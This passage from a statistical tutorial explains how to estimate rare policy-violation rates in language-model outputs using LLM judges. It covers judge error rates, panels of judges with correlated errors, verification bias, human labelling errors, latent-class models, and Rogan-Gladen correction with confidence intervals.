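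The same problem appears in one of Collot and colleagues' own examples, which has 83 violations in 1,000 outputs. The judge with the higher J (0.61) flags 19.6% of outputs, while the other (0.49) flags 11.6%, much closer to the true 8.3%. Small differences in J can also mislead. When the rules included examples, the highest J in Beno's study was 98.1 on a 100-point scale, from a model with a false positive rate of 0.53%. Another model scored 97.9 with a false positive rate of 0.23%. If those rates held where 0.2% of outputs were violations, the first model would flag about 0.73% of outputs and the second about 0.43%.

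A higher J is not always better, even for comparing models. The difference between two flagged rates grows in proportion to J, but when flags are rare, its standard error grows roughly with √p, where p is the flagged rate. The ability to detect a small change therefore depends on J/√p, which is about 10.9 for the current cut-off and 16.0 for the stricter one. The current cut-off would need about 2.2 times as many outputs to detect the same change. At 20% prevalence, the current cut-off does better, in line with Collot and colleagues' advice.

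J is thus a good criterion for comparing models whose violations are common, and for comparing judges tested on different mixes of outputs. It also affects how much a later correction magnifies sampling noise. When violations are rare and the rate won't be corrected, the false positive rate matters more than J, and it should be well below the prevalence the analyst expects.

### Judges that err in different directions

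On *UDHRBench*, human annotators found violations in 1,098 of 3,356 responses, or 32.7%. With detailed instructions, the four judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged rate | Borderline responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89.8% | 11.2% | 36.9% | 62.3% |
| Gemini | 82.0% | 8.6% | 32.6% | 55.0% |
| Grok | 79.1% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 47.1% |
| Fanar | 25.7% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 9.2% |

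Fanar's first three figures cover only the 2,237 responses it labelled. Gemini's rate was almost exactly right because its 198 misses and 195 false flags nearly cancelled out. With briefer instructions, Gemini made 189 misses and 224 false flags, so it went from slightly underestimating the rate to overestimating it.

The last column covers 711 responses that annotators considered partly compliant, which the other columns exclude. Real traffic also contains such responses, so human labellers need a rule for them before anyone can call the judge too strict or too lenient.

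Adding four worked examples to the prompt mostly changed how strict the judges were. Fanar's sensitivity rose to 45.2%, but its false positive rate tripled to 2.7%. ChatGPT's false positive rate fell to 9.5% and its sensitivity to 88.3%. Beno's examples, which explained the boundaries of each rule, usually lowered both error rates.

Judges can also approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues treat valid feedback as the positive class, but if invalid feedback is the violation, most judges had a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%.

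A judge with a sensitivity of 25% and a false positive rate of 4% would flag 5.6% of that feedback, which is below the true rate. But if only 0.2% of the feedback were invalid, the same judge would flag 4.0%, twenty times the true rate.

### When the judge gives no clear verdict

Besides Fanar's low sensitivity, its provider's safety filter blocked many of the requests to judge a response, more often when the response was a violation. With brief instructions, Fanar returned no verdict on 63% of violations and 22% of compliant responses. The true violation rate is 32.7%, but the flagged rate is 6.7% if responses without a verdict are left out, 4.4% if they are counted as compliant, and 39.5% if they are counted as flagged.

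Verdicts can also be missing for technical reasons. Jain and colleagues could not use 9.7% of their judges' outputs, mostly because of missing or mismatched fields, and Zhang excluded 4.6% for formatting errors. Beno counted failed requests as misses when the action was a violation.

When violations are rare, counting missing verdicts as flags can add enough false flags to dominate the estimate. If the running example's judge returned no verdict on 1% of harmless responses, this rule would add about 998 false flags, more than the 679 flags the judge produces now. Excluding responses without verdicts is safe only if verdicts are missing equally often for violations and harmless responses. A better approach is to retry, send any that still lack a verdict to another judge or to people, and report how many responses needed these steps. The validation set should go through the same process.

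Some judges can also label a case as disputed. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. One of them, Qwen3Guard, had a sensitivity of 45.4% and a false positive rate of 6.8% when disputed cases counted as safe. Counting them as unsafe raised these to 60.2% and 14.9%. This gives a higher J, but it would roughly double the flagged rate when violations are rare.

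### Repeated verdicts and panels

A judge can give different verdicts on the same material. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the pairs. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces this noise.

Running a judge repeatedly does not remove a consistent bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 for consistency across repeated runs on one benchmark, where 1 is perfect. Yet swapping the order of the two answers being compared changed its verdict on 36.7% of items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and disagreement between judges. Asking the same judge again with the same prompt helps only with random instability.

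A panel of different judges can do more, provided that their errors differ. Suppose three judges each have the running example's error rates, and an output counts as flagged if at least two flag it. If each judge flags an output with probability q, independently of the others, the majority flags it with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

For violations, q is 0.9 and the majority's sensitivity is 97.2%. For harmless outputs, q is 0.005 and the false positive rate falls to about 0.0075%. If the judges instead make exactly the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge:

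| | True flags | False flags | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 180 | 499 | 0.68% |
| Three judges, independent errors | 194 | 7 | 0.20% |
| Three judges, fully shared errors | 180 | 499 | 0.68% |

Even a limited overlap in the judges' false flags removes much of the panel's benefit. Suppose a fifth of each judge's false flags are on outputs that all three wrongly flag, and the rest are independent. The panel then makes about 105 false flags, nearly all of them on those shared outputs. If misses are still independent, the panel flags 0.30% of outputs, which is 1.5 times the true rate.

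Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the overlap may differ for a clear policy. Still, some attacks make many safety judges fail together.

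The number of votes required to reject an output is also a cut-off. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when any four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%. After repairs to missing verdicts, it also reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four votes worked best. Where violations are much rarer, requiring more votes may work better, because it removes false flags that only a few judges raise.

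## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

Every choice about a judge, from its prompt to its cut-off, depends on how often it misses violations and how often it flags harmless outputs. To measure these error rates, an analyst needs a validation set, which is a collection of outputs labeled by both a human and the judge. How the analyst picks those outputs determines which error rates can be measured.

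### Three ways to pick outputs

The analyst can draw outputs at random, build an enriched set by adding known violations to a random sample, or label only what the judge flagged. With the running example's judge, the three designs compare as follows:

| Outputs that people label | What the labels measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | Prevalence, sensitivity, false positive rate and precision | About 2 violations and 7 flags |
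| 200 known violations and 1,000 random outputs | Sensitivity and false positive rate | Precision in the set is far too high |
| All 679 flagged outputs | Precision | No information about misses |

A random sample can measure everything in principle, but a sample with only two violations has too few to measure sensitivity reliably. If the judge catches both, its measured sensitivity is 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 100%.

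The enriched set fixes this, because with 200 violations the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is about two percentage points. But the judge would correctly flag about 180 of the added violations and wrongly flag about five of the random outputs, so precision in the set would be about 97%, compared with 27% in ordinary use. The measured sensitivity also depends on where the known violations came from. If they came from the judge's own earlier flags, it will be close to 100%. User reports and stress tests can also bias it, because they may supply violations that are easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones. Suppose half of all violations are blatant, and the judge catches 98% of those and 82% of the rest. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but a set of only blatant cases would give 98%.

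Labelling only the flagged outputs shows that 180 of the 679 flags are correct, so at least 0.18% of all outputs are violations. It does not show whether the 99,321 unflagged outputs contain, for example, 20 more violations or 2,000.

### Verification bias

Estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity are biased when people check flagged outputs more often than unflagged ones and the analyst ignores the difference. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in patients who test positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

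Suppose people label all 679 flagged outputs and a random tenth of the unflagged ones. On average they find 180 correct flags, 499 false flags, 2 misses and 9,930 correct passes. Treating these as one sample gives a sensitivity of 180 / 182, or 98.9%, and a false positive rate of 499 / 10,429, or 4.8%. The true rates are 90% and 0.5%. Each labelled unflagged output stands for ten, so counting it ten times corrects the estimates. The counts become 20 misses and 99,300 correct passes, which give the true rates.

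The weights remove the bias but amplify sampling error. If the labellers find no misses, the corrected sensitivity is 100%, and if they find four, it is 82%. The chance of finding none is about one in seven, and so is the chance of finding four or more.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the same instability in medicine. In their example, 500 patients have a scan, and doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal results but only 40 of the 400 with normal results. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Correcting for the unequal biopsy rates changes these to 57% and 91%. The corrected sensitivity is based on five missed cases, and would be 77% with two or 87% with one. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no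 missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

Weighting also requires people to apply the same standard to both groups. If experts study the flagged outputs while others skim the unflagged ones, the others may overlook violations that the judge missed, and weighting can't recover those.

### How many labels the error rates need

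The standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(Se(1 − Se)/m), where Se is the sensitivity and m is the number of violations in the validation set. Measuring a 90% sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 140 violations. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample would need about 70,000 outputs to contain that many.

A small random sample can show reassuringly high agreement with human labels even when the judge misses most violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares human labels with the verdicts of a committee of three language models on 30 runs of AI agents. The committee agreed with the human labels on 24 runs, but a program that never flagged anything would have agreed on 25, because people found violations in only five. The committee caught one of those five, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

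Cohen's kappa (κ) exposes some of this problem. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the observed agreement is 80% and the chance agreement is 76.7%, so κ is only 0.14. A low κ is a useful warning, but it does not distinguish misses from false flags, so an analyst still needs the four counts.

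Harmless outputs are plentiful, but the false positive rate has to be estimated very precisely because violations are rare. In the example, only 200 of 100,000 outputs are violations. Among 1,000 random outputs, the judge makes about five false flags, which gives a 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.2% for the false positive rate. Over all 100,000 outputs, that range corresponds to between about 160 and nearly 1,200 false flags.

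By the 3/n rule, showing that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 non-violations with no false flags. To be likely to pass this test, the judge's true rate has to be well below 0.01%. A judge with a true rate of 0.005% would pass only 22% of the time. For a category as rare as self-harm in GPT-5.4's traffic, at 3.7 per 100,000, an analyst might want to show a false positive rate below 1 per 100,000, which takes 300,000 non-violations with no false flags.

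People do not have to read all of these outputs. False flags occur only among flagged outputs, so people can run the judge on 30,000 random outputs and read only the ones it flags. If 0.2% of the outputs are violations and the judge catches 90% of them, people would read 54 violations plus any false flags. When violations are rare, treating all the unflagged outputs as harmless barely changes the calculation. This shortcut does not work for sensitivity, which depends on how many violations the judge misses. In the running example, a person would have to read about 5,000 unflagged outputs, on average, to find one miss.

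Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the numbers of labelled violations and non-violations separately. An analyst first labels a small pilot set, such as ten of each, and uses the judge's errors on it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In the running example, their formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate gives a split of about 117 non-violations per violation, because the false positive rate applies to 99.8% of outputs. A pilot with ten non-violations would usually not reveal this, because at a false positive rate of 0.5% it would contain no false flags 95% of the time.

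### A real error table

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested office assistants that store past emails and other records and retrieve them when answering new messages. Such an assistant might reveal one patient's treatment in a reply to another. Each message went to the assistant twice, once with memory and once without, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the replies. Human labels on 855 pairs of replies gave this table for breaches of confidentiality in the replies written with memory:

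| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| Not a violation | 95 | 698 | 793 |
| Total | 156 | 699 | 855 |

The judge flagged 18.2% of replies, but by the human labels only 7.3% of replies were violations. Its sensitivity was 98.4%, its false positive rate 12.0% and its precision 39%. It agreed with the human labels on 88.8% of replies but overstated the violation rate by a factor of 2.5. If the same error rates applied to traffic in which 0.2% of replies were violations, the judge would flag about 12% of replies, and fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

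Results for the other types of violation were quite different:

| Type | True rate | Flagged rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 7.3% | 18.2% | 98.4% | 12.0% | 39% |
| Authorization, such as unapproved commitments | 7.5% | 9.5% | 85.9% | 3.3% | 68% |
| Consistency with known facts and policies | 4.7% | 4.8% | 82.5% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Appropriateness, such as an offensive tone | 1.9% | 1.8% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 80% |

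Breaches of confidentiality and authorization were about equally common, so the difference in precision comes almost entirely from the false positive rates. For consistency and appropriateness, the judge's misses and false flags were nearly equal in number, so its violation rates were close to those from the human labels. The sensitivity estimate for appropriateness is based on only 16 violations, and its interval runs from about 48% to 93%.

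Precision also varied with the source of the messages. For violations of any type in replies written with memory, it was 67% for a synthetic medical practice, 47% for a synthetic university registrar and 90% for real emails from the energy company Enron. The published counts imply false positive rates of about 17%, 29% and 1%. Enron had the lowest share of violations, which would normally reduce precision, but the judge made only two false flags there. A pooled figure would not describe any of the three well.

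The errors also affected the study's main comparison. The judge's false positive rate was 4.5% for replies written without memory and 16.5% for those written with it. Adding memory therefore raised the flagged rate by 20.2 percentage points but the human-labelled rate by only 11.0. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not depend on how much memory has built up, and so cannot explain why the flagged rate rose as memory grew. The jump in false positives when memory is first added makes that argument less convincing.

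Sorting the disagreements by cause can show how to improve the judge. In 78 of 159 disagreements, the judge treated standard office work as a violation. In another 31, it cited information that did not appear in the reply, and in 26 it wrongly labeled giving people their own data as a leak.

These figures depend on the human labels being correct. The paper refers to "the human annotator" and reports no agreement between annotators, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 95 false flags another person would have called violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also warn that the rates on their violation-prone prompts are not estimates of how often violations occur in deployment.

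The denominators of published error rates also need checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, on 270 responses labelled by two experts. Both rates are percentages of all 270 responses, with 10 false flags and 26 misses. Combined with the reported precision of 94.4%, these counts imply about 195 violations and 75 non-violations, so the judge missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-violations.

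### Errors in the human labels

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, assuming that labellers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. When violations are rare, even small errors in those labels matter. In the running example, labellers who caught every violation but wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless outputs would count 699 violations, slightly more than the judge's 679 flags.

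Such errors also distort the measured quality of the judge, in a direction that depends on whether people and the judge make the same mistakes:

| Human labels | Human-labelled rate | Judge's measured sensitivity | Judge's measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.20% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% false positives, unrelated to the judge's | 0.70% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% false positives, identical to the judge's | 0.70% | 97% | 0% |

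If the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, most of the outputs they label as violations are harmless ones that the judge correctly doesn't flag, so a good judge appears to miss three-quarters of violations. If the labellers and the judge make identical mistakes, the judge looks almost perfect, and the violation rates measured by both are more than three times too high. Labellers who can see the judge's verdict are more likely to repeat its mistakes, so an analyst should hide the verdict from them.

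Real labellers can have error rates much higher than 0.5%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) compares three human annotators' labels with labels settled by experts on 1,000 responses, 65% of them toxic. The annotators' sensitivity ranged from 79% to 86% and their false positive rates from 7% to 20%. GPT-4 fell within both ranges, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 13%. Annotators may do better on ordinary traffic, which probably contains more plainly harmless material, but a single annotator with a false positive rate near these could not measure a violation rate of 0.2%.

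Some disagreements are careless mistakes that a second reading can catch. Because violations are rare, the second reader can concentrate on the outputs already marked as violations. In a random sample of 10,000 outputs, labellers with a false positive rate of 0.5% would mark about 50 harmless outputs and up to 20 real violations, leaving about 70 to check. This removes false positives but doesn't find violations that the first reader missed.

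Other disagreements arise because the policy does not settle the case. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people judge each response against a written rule. On responses designed to be borderline, the majority matched the benchmark's label 82.7% of the time. Adding more people does not make an unclear rule clearer, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide the case and add the decision to the written instructions for both the people and the judge.

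*AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, kept 243 items, of which 165 had unanimous human labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Reviewers adjudicated the unresolved cases and recorded the final labels separately from the original ones, which preserves the evidence of disagreement. The benchmark also dropped eight items because the scenario was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an analyst measuring prevalence cannot drop such cases, because ordinary traffic contains them. The analyst can instead count them first as violations and then as harmless to see how much the rate depends on them.

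### When the judge's false flags are real errors

A reference label can also be wrong because it is based on a narrower question than the one the judge was given. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered one fact in a set of source passages, had three models answer questions from the altered text, and asked the same three models to check the answers against the originals. One of them, GPT-5.4, also supplied the reference labels by deciding in a separate step whether each answer had adopted the altered fact, but the judges were told to flag any factual error.

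By the reference labels, the judges made 209 false flags on 1,087 verdicts, a false positive rate of 19%. A person reviewed 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the reference label was wrong, and one was unclear. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper bound of 12% on the share of these flags that were false alarms. If that bound held for all 209, the actual false positive rate would be below 3%.

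That calculation is only illustrative, because Selvam and Ghosh chose cases from particular groups to find out why the flags occurred, and a single reviewer applied a strict standard. The audit still shows that a measured false positive rate can come mostly from errors in the labels. Some of the measured misses were also labeling errors. The reviewer checked nine, and three were answers that had not adopted the altered fact.

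Reviewing only disagreements introduces its own bias, because each correction makes the judge look better while mistakes shared by the judge and the reference label stay hidden. Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed 54 cases where the judge and the reference label agreed, and found one wrong label among 23 flags and no missed errors among 31 passes. An analyst who rechecks disagreements should also recheck a random sample of agreements.

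### Estimating errors without a perfect labeller

Latent-class models try to do without perfect labels by inferring the unknown true label from how several imperfect labellers agree. The best-known version for human raters comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each labeller's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each output is a violation, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

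The method usually assumes that labellers make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. For two judges, the chance that both flag an output is then

Se₁·Se₂·θ + FPR₁·FPR₂·(1 − θ).

Every other pattern of verdicts has a similar equation. With three judges, there are seven unknowns (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false positive rates). The eight possible patterns of verdicts give seven independent frequencies, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns. With two judges and one population, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies, too few to solve for them.

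Hui and Walter's method needs only two tests because it applies them to two populations, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: prevalence differs between the populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers. Ordinary traffic and stress-test outputs would have very different prevalences of policy violations, but a language-model judge would probably have different error rates on them.

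Independence is an even more doubtful assumption. In the previous section's panel, all three judges wrongly flag the same 100 or so harmless outputs. The statistical model counts these as violations, because independent judges would almost never all flag the same harmless output. It estimates a prevalence of 0.30%, a sensitivity of 94% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. These estimates are wrong, but they reproduce the frequency of every pattern of verdicts, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

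Real panels have the same problem. For Kohli's nine judges, the Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On a general benchmark, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Using models from different companies therefore gives little protection against shared errors. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07 on the general benchmark, but the small models were much less accurate.

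Some latent-class models allow for shared errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests. They found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates, while allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly. But their simulations had a prevalence of 50% and included one test whose errors were independent of the others'. An analyst using several similar language models as judges on data with very few violations has neither advantage.

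Chen and colleagues prove that if the judges' errors can be related in any way, and there is no outside information about their accuracy, the verdicts are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%. This is because every pattern of flags could be equally common among violations and harmless outputs. Assuming that violations receive at least as many flags as harmless outputs do does not narrow the range.

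Human labels do narrow it. If they show that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then a flagged rate of p implies

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with the lower bound set to zero if it is negative. For the running example's flagged rate of 0.679%, knowing that sensitivity is at least 80% and specificity at least 99.4% puts the prevalence between 0.08% and 0.85%. If the labels show only that specificity is at least 99%, the lower bound falls to zero.

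## Correcting the rate with known sensitivity and specificity

An analyst who knew both of the judge's error rates exactly could work out the prevalence from the flagged rate. As shown earlier, p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by Se − FPR gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p − FPR) / (Se − FPR).

In the running example, this is (0.00679 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.00179 / 0.895 = 0.2%, the true rate. In counts, the correction subtracts the 500 flags the judge would produce on 100,000 harmless responses, which leaves 179. It then divides by Youden's J (0.895) to make up for the missed violations and for subtracting one flag too many.

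The formula works only if the judge flags violations more often than harmless outputs and flags at least some outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so rescaling its flag rate there could not recover the true rate.

Sensitivity and specificity must also use the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* gives an example in which a judge flags 10% of turns. With a sensitivity of about 20% and a range of assumed specificities, the correction gives a true rate between 29% and 56%. But that sensitivity is the share of defect patterns the judge caught, not the share of defective turns, so the paper presents the result only as an illustration.

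### Three sources of error

In practice, the analyst has to estimate all three inputs from samples. Suppose the judge labels n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ non-violations and m₁ violations for the validation set. The variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

The three terms in the square brackets come from the flagged rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. With 1,000 labelled non-violations and 200 labelled violations, they contribute very unequally in the running example:

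| Source of error | Sample | Standard error it adds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 100,000 responses | 0.03 |
| False positive rate | 1,000 non-violations | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity | 200 violations | 0.005 |
| All three combined | | 0.25 |

The combined standard error is larger than the 0.2% the analyst is trying to measure. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, so running the judge on more responses would barely help. Labelling 10,000 non-violations would cut the standard error to 0.08 points, and labelling 100,000 would cut it to 0.04.

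Because the correction divides the variance by J², a weak judge makes the corrected rate much less precise. A J of 0.895 raises the standard error by only 12%, but a J of 0.5 doubles it. Fiedler estimated a J of just 0.094 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to biology questions. A J that small multiplies the standard error by about 11, and the intervals for Gemma 3's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

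A cut-off with a lower J can still give a more precise correction. The stricter cut-off considered earlier, with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, has a J of only 0.70. With the same validation set, its corrected rate has a standard error of 0.10 points, compared with 0.25 points for the current cut-off, because estimates of a false positive rate near zero vary less from sample to sample.

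### An interval that includes the judge's uncertainty

Treating the measured error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about 0.14% to 0.26% for the running example. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object to this practice because researchers estimate error rates from data and never know them exactly.

Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. The method first adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two to each of the judge's flagged and unflagged totals. It then recalculates the corrected rate, shifts it slightly, and applies the variance formula. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 non-violations and catches 180 of 200 violations, the adjusted false positive rate is 6/1,002 and the adjusted sensitivity is 181/202. The resulting interval, 0 to 0.63%,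 narrowly excludes the raw rate of 0.68% but includes both zero and three times the true rate.

The added counts matter most when the validation set contains no false flags. At the stricter cut-off, this would happen in about 61% of validation sets with 1,000 non-violations. The ordinary variance formula would then assign no uncertainty to the estimated false positive rate of zero.

Flor, Weiß and colleagues tested several intervals on nearly a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020). They drew prevalence from 0% to 100%, and sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 100%. The intervals from four older methods contained the true prevalence much less often than their stated 95%. Three of those methods treat the error rates as known, and the fourth relies on a poor approximation. The Lang–Reiczigel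 interval and a Bayesian one came close to 95%.

Resampling can also carry uncertainty in the error rates into the corrected rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. To correct the share of similar pairs, the researchers redrew the 82 papers and both error rates 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. Redrawing whole papers accounts for pairs from the same paper being related. But redrawing the error rates this way has the same weakness as the ordinary formula when the labelled set contains no false flags, because every redrawn set will also contain none.

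### Negative violation rates

The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured false positive rate is higher than the flagged rate. In the running example, the outcome depends on how many false flags happen to occur among the 1,000 labelled non-violations:

| False flags found | Measured FPR | Corrected rate | Chance of this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.64% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.42% | 14% |
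| 5 | 0.5% | 0.20% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.7% | −0.02% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.9% | −0.25% | 4% |

Each extra false flag in the validation set lowers the corrected rate by about 0.11 points. The corrected rate is negative if there are seven or more false flags (about 24% of the time) and more than double the true rate if there are three or fewer (about 26% of the time). So about half of all validation sets of this size produce one of these two errors.

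The problem is worse for rarer categories, such as self-harm at 3.7 per 100,000 turns. A single false flag among 1,000 labelled non-violations would imply 100 false flags per 100,000, which would push the corrected rate far below zero. If the sample had no false flags, the correction would subtract nothing.

Analysts usually replace a negative result with zero. This avoids reporting an impossible value, but it raises the average estimate because it increases the negative estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. In the running example, the average rises from 0.20% to about 0.23%. Readers may also take a reported zero as evidence that the model never breaks the policy, when the data may be compatible with a rate of several violations per thousand. The analyst should report the original negative value and the interval alongside the zero.

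A negative value can also mean that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless outputs in a validation set but flags only 0.7% of ordinary traffic, and both samples are large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct the observed rate until someone has established whether the error rates apply.

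### When correction increases the total error

An estimate's total error is often measured by the mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance. Correction removes most of the bias but adds variance, so it can make the total error larger. Matthias Greiner showed this for diagnostic tests in 2003, as Fiedler recounts, using an approximation that he confirmed by simulation.

In the running example, the raw rate is too high by 0.48 points and has little random variation. The corrected rate, with a standard error of 0.25 points, is a clear improvement. But with fewer than about 270 labelled non-violations, the corrected rate has a larger mean squared error than the raw rate. Replacing negative corrected rates with zero lowers that threshold to about 70, because it limits how far the estimate can fall.

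With the stricter cut-off, however, correction makes the estimate less accurate. The raw rate is 0.19%, with a typical error of 0.017 percentage points, including random variation. Correcting it with 1,000 labelled non-violations raises the typical error to about 0.10 points, six times as much. Correction also increases the error at the current cut-off if prevalence is near 4.8%, because misses and false flags cancel in the raw rate there.

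An analyst can't keep a raw rate just because it looks plausible, since its accuracy depends on the unknown prevalence. Reporting both the raw and corrected rates, with the interval for the corrected one, shows how much the conclusion depends on the correction.

### What Lee and colleagues tested

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in the simulation described earlier, where the judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Each run also had 200 human-labelled outputs, split equally between the two classes. The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, unlike the interval around the raw rate.

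The lowest nonzero true rate in that simulation was 5%, which is 25 times the running example's 0.2%. At 0.2%, with 1,000 labelled non-violations and 200 labelled violations, the interval still contains the true rate for about 95% of validation sets, but it is often too wide to be of much use.

After the pilot sample described earlier, Lee and colleagues divide the remaining labels between the classes according to the rule

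m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√(FPR / (1 − Se)).

In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. For the running example, the rule gives about 33 non-violations per violation, while a ratio of 117 minimises the full variance formula. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, which is a poor substitute when most flags are false. Even so, with 1,200 labels in total, both splits give a standard error of about 0.23 points, compared with 0.32 for an equal split.

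The team also used real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and taking the human votes as correct. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the comparisons to measure the judge's errors and the rest to estimate the win rates. Correcting for these errors reduced the average bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

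With other judges, the researchers checked how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Comparisons used to measure errors | Correct order, raw rates | Correct order, corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw rates already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few labels mostly added noise. This is an example of Greiner's result in real data. Correction helped with four times as many labels, but the raw rates also did worse in that test, probably because there were fewer comparisons left to estimate them from.

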